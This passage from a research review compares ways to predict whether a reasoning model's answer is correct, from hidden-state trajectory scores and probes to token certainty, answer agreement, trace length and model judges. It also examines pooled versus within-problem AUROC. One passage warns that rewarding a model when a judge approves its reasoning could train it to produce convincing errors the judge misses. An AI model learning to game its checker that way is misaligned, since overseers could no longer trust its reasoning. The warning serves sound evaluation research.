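layer change[t, ℓ] = ‖h[t, ℓ] − h[t, ℓ−1]‖

They compared these distances in correct and incorrect traces from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model. Both distances tended to be larger in correct traces, especially near the end. The difference in time change extended over many of the higher layers, while the difference in layer change was concentrated in a few. They therefore measured time change and used layer change to determine which layers count most.

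The weights come from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 and gives larger numbers more weight:

weight[t, ℓ] = exp(layer change[t, ℓ] / τ) / Σₖ exp(layer change[t, k] / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the largest layer change. Furuya and Tanimura set it to 1. For each token, they multiply each layer's time change by its weight and add up the results. StALT is the average of these sums over the trace, starting from the second token because the first has no predecessor:

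StALT = 1/(T−1) · Σₜ Σ₍ℓ₎ weight[t, ℓ] · time change[t, ℓ]

Here is the calculation for one token in a model with two layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer change | 1 | 3 |
| exp(layer change) | 2.72 | 20.09 |
| Weight | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Time change | 2 | 5 |
| Weight × time change | 0.24 | 4.40 |

The token contributes 4.64, compared with 3.5 if both layers counted equally. The result is closer to 5 because layer 2 changed the token's hidden state more.

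In practice the weighting is much more extreme than this. If the layer changes were 10 and 30, layer 2 would get more than 99.9999% of the weight. Furuya and Tanimura tried a range of temperatures on ten combinations of model and task. In all eight that used Qwen3 or GPT-OSS-20B models, a temperature of 1 gave the same AUROC, to four decimal places, as using only the layer with the largest change. For these models, StALT is effectively the average time change at whichever layer alters each token most. Choosing a layer usually helps. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.67 when all layers counted equally.

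StALT is higher for correct traces, whereas Vilas and colleagues found that wrong answers go with more total movement, measured as Cumulative Change. The two findings are compatible because StALT averages movement over steps, while Cumulative Change adds it up. For example, a wrong trace with 20 steps of length 3 has a total movement of 60 and an average of 3, while a correct trace with 10 steps of length 4 has a total of 40 and an average of 4.

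Furuya and Tanimura also conclude that the signal lies mainly in how far the hidden states move, not in which direction, because replacing distance with cosine similarity often brought AUROC below 0.5. But similarity falls as change increases, so AUROC would also be low if correct traces changed direction more. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the similarity between neighbouring tokens had an AUROC of 0.16. Reversing the score gives 0.84, slightly better than StALT's 0.81. On harder maths, the reversed score does worse than StALT but still better than chance. These results support using movement to assess reasoning, but they weaken the claim that the signal is mainly in distance.

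### StALT and the length of the trace

The simplest alternative to StALT is to count the tokens in the response and treat shorter responses as more likely to be right. This requires no access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC of StALT first and of token count second. MMLU-Pro is a large set of multiple-choice questions, which Furuya and Tanimura divide into science and technical subjects (STEM) and subjects such as law and history. The last two models in the table are not reasoning models.

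| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
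| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.69 |

For the three Qwen3 models, StALT is better than token count in 9 of the 15 comparisons, level in 4 and worse in 2. The difference is small, with an average AUROC of 0.74 for StALT and 0.73 for token count. For the other two reasoning models, token count is better in all ten comparisons, with an average of 0.70 against 0.61. Furuya and Tanimura designed StALT after studying a Qwen3 model, so the formula may suit that family better than others. They expected StALT to do badly on the last two models, which do not write long reasoning traces. But it is also close to chance on some tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which is a reasoning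 model.

The better evidence for StALT is how its performance varies by subject. With Qwen3-4B, its AUROC falls from 0.79 on STEM questions to 0.68 on the others, while the AUROC of token-probability entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.72. This fits the idea that StALT reflects reasoning, which matters less when a question mainly calls for recall, and it is good evidence that StALT is not just another measure of confidence. But the AUROC of token count also falls, from 0.74 to 0.68, so the pattern does not distinguish StALT from length.

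Furuya and Tanimura tested whether trace length explains StALT's results on one model and one task, Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. They grouped traces of similar length and calculated AUROC within each group. StALT still separated right answers from wrong ones, so length is not the whole explanation in this case. However, the groups were coarse, and traces of similar length can still come from problems of different difficulty. The check would be more useful for GPT-OSS-20B, where token count separates right answers from wrong ones much better than StALT does.

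Other tests suggest that most of the signal comes from the reasoning itself. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, StALT scored 0.75 using only the tokens of the reasoning trace and 0.57 using only those of the final written answer. It scored 0.69 using only the first quarter of the response. A monitor could not reproduce that last test exactly while the response is being generated, because the response's full length is unknown until it ends.

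### Effort and correctness

A correlation between movement and correct answers doesn't show that movement reflects reasoning. To test whether it does, Furuya and Tanimura varied how much reasoning a model had to do and checked whether StALT changed too. They used Qwen3-4B and 472 problems with whole-number answers. The problems came from s1K-1.1, a collection of mostly mathematical problems with solutions by the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

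They first compared the base model with the version trained for reasoning, and ran the trained version with its thinking mode off and on. StALT and accuracy both rose from the base model to the trained one, and rose again when thinking was turned on. With thinking off, the trained model's output was only a little longer than the base model's, so length doesn't explain the first rise.

They then put some or all of DeepSeek-R1's solution in the prompt. If StALT reflects the model's own work, it should fall when the prompt already contains that work. Average StALT did fall when the prompt contained half of the solution, but it returned almost to its starting level when the prompt contained all of it. It recovered because more of the traces were correct, and correct traces have higher StALT on average. Suppose half the traces are correct, and correct traces average 10 while incorrect ones average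 8. The overall average is 9. If help lowers the average for correct traces to 9.5 but makes every answer correct, the overall average rises to 9.5. Furuya and Tanimura found that StALT fell within both the correct and the incorrect groups, in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B.

Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly during training, while StALT fell steadily. They attribute this to the model relying more on memorised patterns and doing less work of its own.

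These experiments are the best evidence that StALT tracks something like effort, but some are stronger than others. StALT is a raw distance, so a change in the model's weights that shrank its hidden states would lower the score even if the model reasoned the same way. This could affect the fine-tuning result and the comparison with the base model, but not the tests of thinking mode or of solutions in the prompt, where the weights stayed the same.

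The thinking-mode result did not hold on GPQA. Turning thinking on greatly improved accuracy there and nearly tripled the length of the output, but StALT fell back to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that a long trace about science contains many tokens where the model is recalling facts or comparing options, and that these lower the average. This is plausible, since a per-token average can fall even when the total work rises, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

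The deep-thinking ratio has the same problem. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting, accuracy went up and the ratio went down. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens and revises each one less in its later layers, and they warn that ratios may not be comparable across models or settings. They also show two attempts at the same AIME problem, a correct one with 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and an incorrect one with 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. That works out to about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct attempt and 3,850 in the incorrect one. If each deep-thinking token counts as a unit of effort, the incorrect attempt took more than five times as much effort.

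So even a perfect measure of effort would not measure correctness. A model can get an easy problem right with little effort, or put a lot of effort into a hard one and still get it wrong. Effort and correctness are correlated only when extra effort determines whether the model succeeds, as it may when a single model is given hard maths problems. Fine-tuning on the solutions removes this correlation because the model can then get the answer without the effort. If someone chose a StALT cut-off before the fine-tuning and rejected every trace below it, they would reject more answers afterwards, even though more of the answers were right.

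The score may be working as intended here, because a memorised answer involves no reasoning and should score low. In that case, AUROC against correct answers is the wrong test, and researchers would need an independent way to establish how much reasoning took place. Furuya and Tanimura describe StALT as "a diagnostic for model analysis rather than a deployment criterion".

### Learning from the whole path

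Some researchers accept that movement carries information but doubt that a fixed formula can extract it reliably. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested several measures of how hidden states move through the layers, including speed, acceleration, curvature and total distance. They ran the model on multiple-choice questions, each followed by one of its possible answers. Speed worked best overall, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

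They therefore gave up the label-free approach and trained a classifier on the path. For every token, they took the differences between the hidden states at neighbouring layers and fed them in order into an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The final summary gives the probability that the answer is right. Unlike StALT, the classifier receives the direction of each change as well as its size, and it learns from labelled examples which patterns matter.

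The method's main advantage was in transferring to other datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, Damirchi and colleagues trained one classifier on each of eight datasets and tested it on other datasets. In all eight cases, their method had a higher average accuracy than a linear probe on the middle layer, by 0.8 to 11.7 points. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their method averaged 79.3% on the other datasets, compared with 70.5% for the probe.

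About half of that gap comes from one odd result. The ARC-trained classifier scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while a classifier trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the averages are 76.8% and 72.6%.

Two further tests suggest that the whole path matters. A network given the same differences without their order averaged 73.2% on the other datasets, and an LSTM given only one layer averaged 70.4%. Whether movement is the important part is less clear. When Damirchi and colleagues gave the LSTM the hidden states instead of the differences between them, it transferred better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about equally well after training on an easier version of ARC, and worse after training on a third dataset (69.9% against 76.8%). Much of the gain may therefore come from reading every token and layer, which the linear probe could not do. All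 these tests used answers supplied by the benchmark, so they do not show how well the method would work on long traces that a model writes itself.

In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on models' own reasoning. They used labelled traces to find the eight directions in which correct and incorrect reasoning move most differently, then measured how far the last layer's hidden state travels per token along those directions and how sharply its path bends. Correct traces tended to travel further per token and bend less. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model, the method's AUROC on MATH was 0.749, almost the same as a simple probe's 0.747. On GPQA, the method scored 0.83 and the probe 0.76. The version of Chain-of-Embedding they tested, which uses no labels, scored 0.62 on MATH and 0.50 on GPQA.

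## The case for outputs: text, token probabilities and repeated answers as evidence

Probes and label-free measures require access to a model's hidden states. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Researchers who favour output-based checks also argue that, even with access, most users would learn little more from hidden states than from the output.

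Anyone with the text and the model's weights can recompute every hidden state, so in principle the hidden states give that reader no information about an attempt that the text lacks. But the information may be much easier to extract from one than from the other. A single weighted sum of a hidden state's values might reveal an arithmetic slip that a reader could find only by redoing the calculation. Settling the dispute therefore requires testing what practical checks can extract and how much effort they take.

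### What each check needs

| Check | What the user needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Text | None |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens |
| Token-level certainty | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement | Text of several answers | One full trace per extra answer |
| Trained text classifier | Text, and labelled answers for training | One run of the classifier |
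| Second model as judge | Text | One run of the judge, often with its own long reasoning |
| Probe, for comparison | Hidden states, and labelled answers for training | Almost none |

Outputs are easier to get than hidden states, but output-based checks can take more compute. Measuring agreement among ten answers requires generating ten traces, while a probe needs only one.

Asking the model how sure it is takes the least effort. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, had three open reasoning models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, on 17 tasks ranging from maths to law. They compared this with agreement and with a simple mixture of the two:

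agreement = runs that gave the most common answer / all runs

combined score = ½ · agreement + ½ · average stated confidence of those runs

In maths, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 with one run and 0.81 with eight. Agreement reached 0.79 with eight runs. The combined score reached 0.84 with only two runs and 0.88 with eight. It also did best in science and the humanities, though by smaller margins. The jump at two runs makes sense because two answers can only match or differ, so agreement alone leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. However, each question gets a single score for its most common answer, so these figures measure how well the scores identify which questions' answers to trust. They don't measure how well the scores choose between attempts at the same question.

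Agreement has more refined versions. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the runs spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of runs in group c. If ten runs split 6, 3 and 1, agreement is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.90. If six runs agree and the other four all differ, agreement is still 0.6 but the entropy is 1.23. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, also measure perturbation consistency. They reword a problem in seven ways that keep its meaning, and count how many of the 21 pairs of answers match.

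*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 methods on questions that models answered without written reasoning. Two measures of how similar the sampled answers were ranked highest, followed by the probability of the whole answer. None of the 16 methods reads hidden states, so the ranking shows which output-based check to use but not whether a probe would beat it.

### Token-level certainty

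Token probabilities come from the same run as the answer, so they take almost no extra compute. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues compare four ways to turn them into a score. They compute each score at every position from the probabilities of the 20 most probable next tokens, p₀ (the highest) to p₁₉, and average it over the trace. The example below uses three tokens instead of 20, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in case A and 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in case B.

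| Measure | Formula, with K tokens | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum log probability | log p₀ | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Self-certainty | −(1/K) · Σ log pⱼ | 2.37 | 2.03 |
| Logit gap | log p₀ − log p₍K₋₁₎ | 4.50 | 2.89 |

Higher values mean more certainty. The favourite token is equally probable in both cases, so the first measure cannot tell them apart. Self-certainty and the logit gap also depend heavily on how improbable the least likely alternatives are. (A logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between the log probabilities.)

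Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, with 512 responses to each question. They calculated the within-problem AUROC and a between-problem counterpart, which is the probability that the question a model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.615 within problems and 0.740 between problems. Self-certainty had similar results, while negative entropy and maximum log probability were near chance within problems, at 0.53. The between-problem figure was higher than the within-problem figure in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

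The logit gap's pooled AUROC was 0.799, but about 99% of the pairs behind that figure compare responses to different questions, so it isn't strong evidence about individual attempts. The within-problem AUROC varied by model, at 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Between-problem figures are higher than within-problem figures partly because of questions that a model always or never got right. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the logit gap's between-problem figure fell to 0.666, and the difference from its within-problem figure was no longer statistically clear. The difference remained for negative entropy and maximum log probability.

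The position of the tokens also matters. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions almost as well as the whole trace did (0.723 against 0.740), but their within-problem AUROC was 0.500, which is chance. The last 1,000 tokens scored 0.626 within problems, slightly better than the whole trace, and the last 5% of the trace scored 0.651. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens made almost no difference. So the early tokens indicate how hard a question is for the model, and any information that certainty gives about a single attempt comes mostly from tokens near the end.

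Even there the signal is weak, partly because certainty depends on the kind of text the model is writing. In every model, average certainty was higher for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for words. It was also higher for the later pieces of a word split across several tokens, since the first piece usually determines the rest. A trace full of equations can therefore score higher than one full of prose without being more likely to be right.

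### Using certainty to sample and vote

Zhou and colleagues turned these findings into a sampling method, which uses early certainty to decide how many traces to generate and late certainty to weight the votes:

1. Generate complete traces for a question, one after another.
2. Count a trace as qualifying if its average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches a threshold, set for each model on a separate benchmark.
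3. Stop after 32 qualifying traces, or after 256 traces in total.
4. Rank all the traces with a valid answer by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on.
5. Choose the answer with the most votes.

Easy questions usually stop at 32 traces, while harder ones get more. The method answered 79.54% of questions correctly, against 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 traces, and used 17.6% as many tokens. Some simpler alternatives show where the gains come from:

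| Sampling | Voting | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 256 traces | Majority | 78.71% | 100% |
| Fixed 32 traces | Majority | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early certainty | Majority | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Fixed 256 traces | Weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |
| Early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Most of the saving comes from taking fewer traces, which a fixed limit of 32 achieves without any certainty score. The early-certainty rule improves accuracy by 0.17 points over that fixed limit but uses about 40% more tokens. Weighting the votes adds 1.10 points, so the weak late signal contributes more to accuracy than the stronger early one. A weighted vote over a fixed 32 traces would be the natural baseline for the method.

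The overall gain is also small. The full method did better than the 256-trace majority vote for three models and slightly worse for the other two. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one more right answer on either set raises a model's average over the three benchmarks by 1.1 points.

Weighted voting has done less well elsewhere. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. Weighted voting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations. The two chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues used at least 32 answers per question, which gives a reweighted vote more chances to change the result.

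A simple average over tokens may also discard useful information. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a network on the sequence of token confidences, and the learned representation separates correct traces from incorrect ones more clearly than the raw sequence does. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) finds that the way uncertainty rises and falls over a trace predicts whether the answer is right. Both methods are less simple than a fixed formula, as is the one Damirchi and colleagues used on hidden states.

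### Length, wording and a second reader

Checking a trace's length takes the least compute of any check, and it works surprisingly well. On all four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. Althoubi found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Token count also matched or beat StALT in most of Furuya and Tanimura's comparisons.

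Some checks that appear to measure a trace's content mostly measure its length. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The count's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the part that length could predict. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses the ratio of hedging to checking, and reports AUROCs from 0.77 for a small model to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. A ratio depends less directly on length than a count does, but longer traces may still contain more hedging relative to checking.

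Another approach is to track when the answer becomes clear in the text. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares successive stretches of a trace with each possible answer, using only the text.

With labelled examples, one can train a model to judge answers from their text. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight models' graded answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The fine-tuned model predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.805 and 0.738 for those models' own stated confidence. Its scores are as good as most of the probe results on reasoning tasks, although the answers averaged only 198 tokens and the training used roughly 10,000 graded answers per model. The method needs at least as much ground truth as a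 probe, but no access to the judged model's internals.

A judge can also work without special training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and then judge one another's solutions. Judges recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to catch wrong ones did not vary consistently with difficulty. A good judge can partly make up for a weaker solver. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models shrank by about three quarters.

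Tests and formal proof checkers also use only outputs, but they check an answer directly, while a confidence score estimates whether it is correct. Running a program on a test case shows whether it works in that case, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Researchers use both as ground truth to grade the other checks. However, tests can miss bugs, and a checked proof may prove a formal statement that differs from the intended problem. When tests or proof checkers are available, they still usually make a confidence score unnecessary for a finished answer.

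### Probes and outputs on the same answers

Whether hidden states add anything depends heavily on which output-based check they are up against. Kirin's logic puzzles show this most clearly, because several predictors judged the same 412 answers, 45 of them wrong. All but one used the first 48 tokens of the trace:

| What the predictor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0.552 |
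| Text, as word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Prompt length and number of proof steps needed | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa model | 0.770 |

The probe does much better than token probabilities but only about as well as DeBERTa, a language model often used to classify text. DeBERTa's result depends heavily on which answer is graded, though. The model being probed sometimes gave more than one final answer, and when Kirin graded the first one instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC dropped to 0.523 while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

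Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles. The probe scored 0.683 and token probabilities 0.530, but adding six facts about the puzzle to the token probabilities raised their score to 0.681. One of those facts was the correct option, which a user would not know. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the improvement could be due to chance. Given pairs of answers to the same puzzle, a classifier based on word frequencies picked the right one 75% of the time, about the same as the probe's 74%.

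The probe had a clearer advantage later in the trace. When Kirin applied it to the trace up to the line with the final answer, it scored 0.763 on 680 puzzles, against 0.652 for a combination of length and token probabilities. But more than half of the answers in an audited subset had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking answers more than predicting them. When several answers to a puzzle were available, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve the choice of which puzzles to leave unanswered.

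Other studies fit this pattern. Orgad and colleagues' probes beat token probabilities by 0.04 to 0.21 on trivia and maths, but Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe beat a word classifier by only 0.05. In Subhnil and colleagues' study, a probe scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for text features and 0.59 for a weaker text classifier. Althoubi combined six signals, including a last-token probe, but the combination did no better than agreement alone on benchmarks not used for fitting.

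If a model's hidden states held information about its own correctness that other models lack, its correctness should be easier to predict from its own hidden states than from another model's. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether the Llama model would answer correctly. The Llama model's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and the Qwen model's 78.2%, so the Llama model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness.

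Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with probes in *Masked by Consensus*. They found that such a test can miss private information, because models tend to get the same questions right and another model's hidden states can therefore be a good substitute. So they looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states then did about 5% better than probes on another model's, but on maths problems they still had no advantage. The probes used only the question, so these results are evidence about predicting success before an attempt, not about tracking the attempt as it unfolds.

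### Where outputs mislead

The case for reading hidden states is strongest where outputs are systematically misleading, and stated confidence is the most obvious example. In Del and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57 on law questions with one run. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, its calibration error was 0.16 for both models.

Agreement can fail for a less obvious reason, which is that a model may repeat the same mistake. Suppose three of eight attempts are right. If the five wrong ones all give different answers, the right answer wins the vote with three votes to one. If they all give the same answer, it loses by five to three. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to a problem match:

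C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give answer a. The index is 0 if the five wrong answers all differ and 1 if they are all the same.

Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so Althoubi could test the effect of reasoning directly. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the index from 0.38 to 0.51. The index rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Althoubi could repeat nine of these comparisons using only problems where both modes made at least two errors, and the index rose in all nine.

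The damage to voting was limited because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most attempts failed, by a factor of 2.7 on average. But the remaining errors are harder to detect. In earlier work by Tan and colleagues, cited by Althoubi, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied. A probe might help in such cases, since Orgad and colleagues' probe often found a right answer among many copies of the same wrong one.

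Token probabilities can mean different things with reasoning on and off. In Althoubi's fitted combination of signals for Qwen3-8B, a more probable answer token counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi's explanation is that a long trace has usually determined the answer before the model writes it down, so the token's probability reflects how strongly the trace points to that answer, whether or not it is right.

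Judging a trace by its text is also harder when the model has learned to write convincingly. If developers reward a model whenever a judge approves of its reasoning, they also reward errors that the judge misses, and training could make such errors more common. Even without such training, better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, judges caught far fewer of the strong solvers' errors than of the weak solvers' errors. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o helped little when the solver was strong.

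## Do internal signals describe the attempt, or the problem and the length of the trace?

The sceptics' main objection to hidden-state readings is that a probe tested on many problems at once can score well by recognising the hard ones, even if its score carries no information about how a particular attempt is going. Kirin compares this to a teacher who knows that a problem is hard and can often predict that a student will get it wrong, without watching the student work. Bulut concludes that researchers should treat pooled AUROCs for reasoning as measurements of difficulty until a within-problem comparison, or a baseline that uses only the question, shows otherwise.

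A signal that appears to detect wrong answers may also be measuring only the length of the trace. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, and many statistics of hidden states change with length whatever the model is doing.

### What a pooled AUROC is made of

Bulut sorts the pairs of correct and incorrect traces behind a pooled AUROC by whether both come from the same model's attempts at the same problem. If λ is the share of pairs that do, then

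pooled AUROC = λ · within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-problem AUROC

In the earlier two-problem example, 32 of the 100 pairs came from the same problem, and the within-problem AUROC was 0.50. The other 68 pairs received 64 credits, or 0.94 per pair. The formula gives 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80, as before.

A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of 0.50, but its between-problem AUROC can be high, and this usually has nearly all the weight in the pooled AUROC. With M problems and the same number of attempts at each, the within-problem weight λ is at most 1/M. For example, with 100 problems, a λ of 0.01 and a between-problem AUROC of 0.80, raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90 raises the pooled AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.801.

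With one trace per problem, λ is zero and the within-problem part is missing. The pooled figure is then ambiguous, because a score that tracked each attempt perfectly would also rank traces from different problems perfectly. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by collecting many attempts at each problem and comparing attempts at the same problem. If they have only one attempt per problem, they can test whether the signal improves on a predictor given only the question. An improvement is weaker evidence, because the hidden states may just measure difficulty better than that predictor does.

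### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how high an AUROC problem difficulty alone could produce, using 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. The predictor for each answer was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the predictor was whether that attempt was correct. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace or the wording of the question. The same method reached 0.917 on GPQA Diamond, with 256 attempts per question by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

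These figures are high even though the predictor always scores an incorrect attempt above a correct one on the same problem. If three of five attempts are correct, a correct attempt has two successes among the other four and scores 0.50, while an incorrect one has three and scores 0.75.

Published AUROCs for reasoning probes range from about 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty could account for them, though this doesn't show that it does. The predictor requires other attempts that have already been marked, and these may reveal more about difficulty than a probe can extract from a question. The result also depends on how much the problems differ, and the same method scored 0.981 on another set described below. A fair comparison has to test the probe and the difficulty baseline on the same problems and traces.

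### The first four tokens

Bulut made such a comparison for a claim in David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David trained probes on the last-layer hidden states of Qwen3-8B after it had written between 4 and 512 tokens of a trace. After only four tokens, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline using token entropy and length. David concluded that the model assesses its own chances of success very early.

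The first four tokens are barely an opening phrase, but through attention their hidden states can already reflect the whole problem. David's choice of problems also made difficulty unusually predictive of success. Half came from the two easiest levels of MATH and half from the two hardest, with none from the middle. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it was using more than the split between them. But problems within each half still differ in difficulty, and David generated only one trace per problem.

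For the reconstruction, Bulut used a public collection of traces written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 256 traces for each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the traces through a compressed copy of the model to obtain hidden states, then trained a probe by nearly the same recipe as David's. The pooled AUROC uses eight traces per problem. The within-problem AUROC uses all 256 traces for each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, and gives more weight to problems with more failures.

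| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled figure matches David's, but the probe cannot distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. The 95% confidence interval for the within-problem figure runs from 0.466 to 0.527, so a large average effect is unlikely. Token certainty, described earlier, follows the same pattern. Measured on early tokens, it ranks questions well but ranks attempts at the same question no better than chance.

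Bulut's results match David's only at the start of the trace. David's AUROC stayed at around 0.8 for roughly the first 100 tokens, while Bulut's had fallen to 0.56 by token 32. Bulut's explanation is that early hidden states contain information from the prompt, which fades as the model writes. Differences between the experiments could also matter, since David used another model and 1,500 problems, while Bulut's probe had only 128 from which to learn what makes a problem hard. The reconstruction is good evidence that an AUROC of 0.85 can arise almost entirely from differences between problems, but weaker evidence about what David's probe was detecting 50 or 100 tokens into a trace.

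### What remains within a problem

A probe trained on pooled traces may learn problem difficulty, the easiest way to score well, and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. After seeing the main results, Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which left only the differences between traces for the same problem. A probe trained on these differences was still at chance after four tokens. It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588, then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

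Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, so the signal could differ between problems. For three of them, the probe did well after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In two of these, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem, which was already evident in the opening tokens. In the third, failed and successful traces had similar lengths, so their content seems to have differed from the start.

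These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect the average. The signal might still be useful for catching rare failures on easy problems, but Bulut found no such signal on the problems with the most failures.

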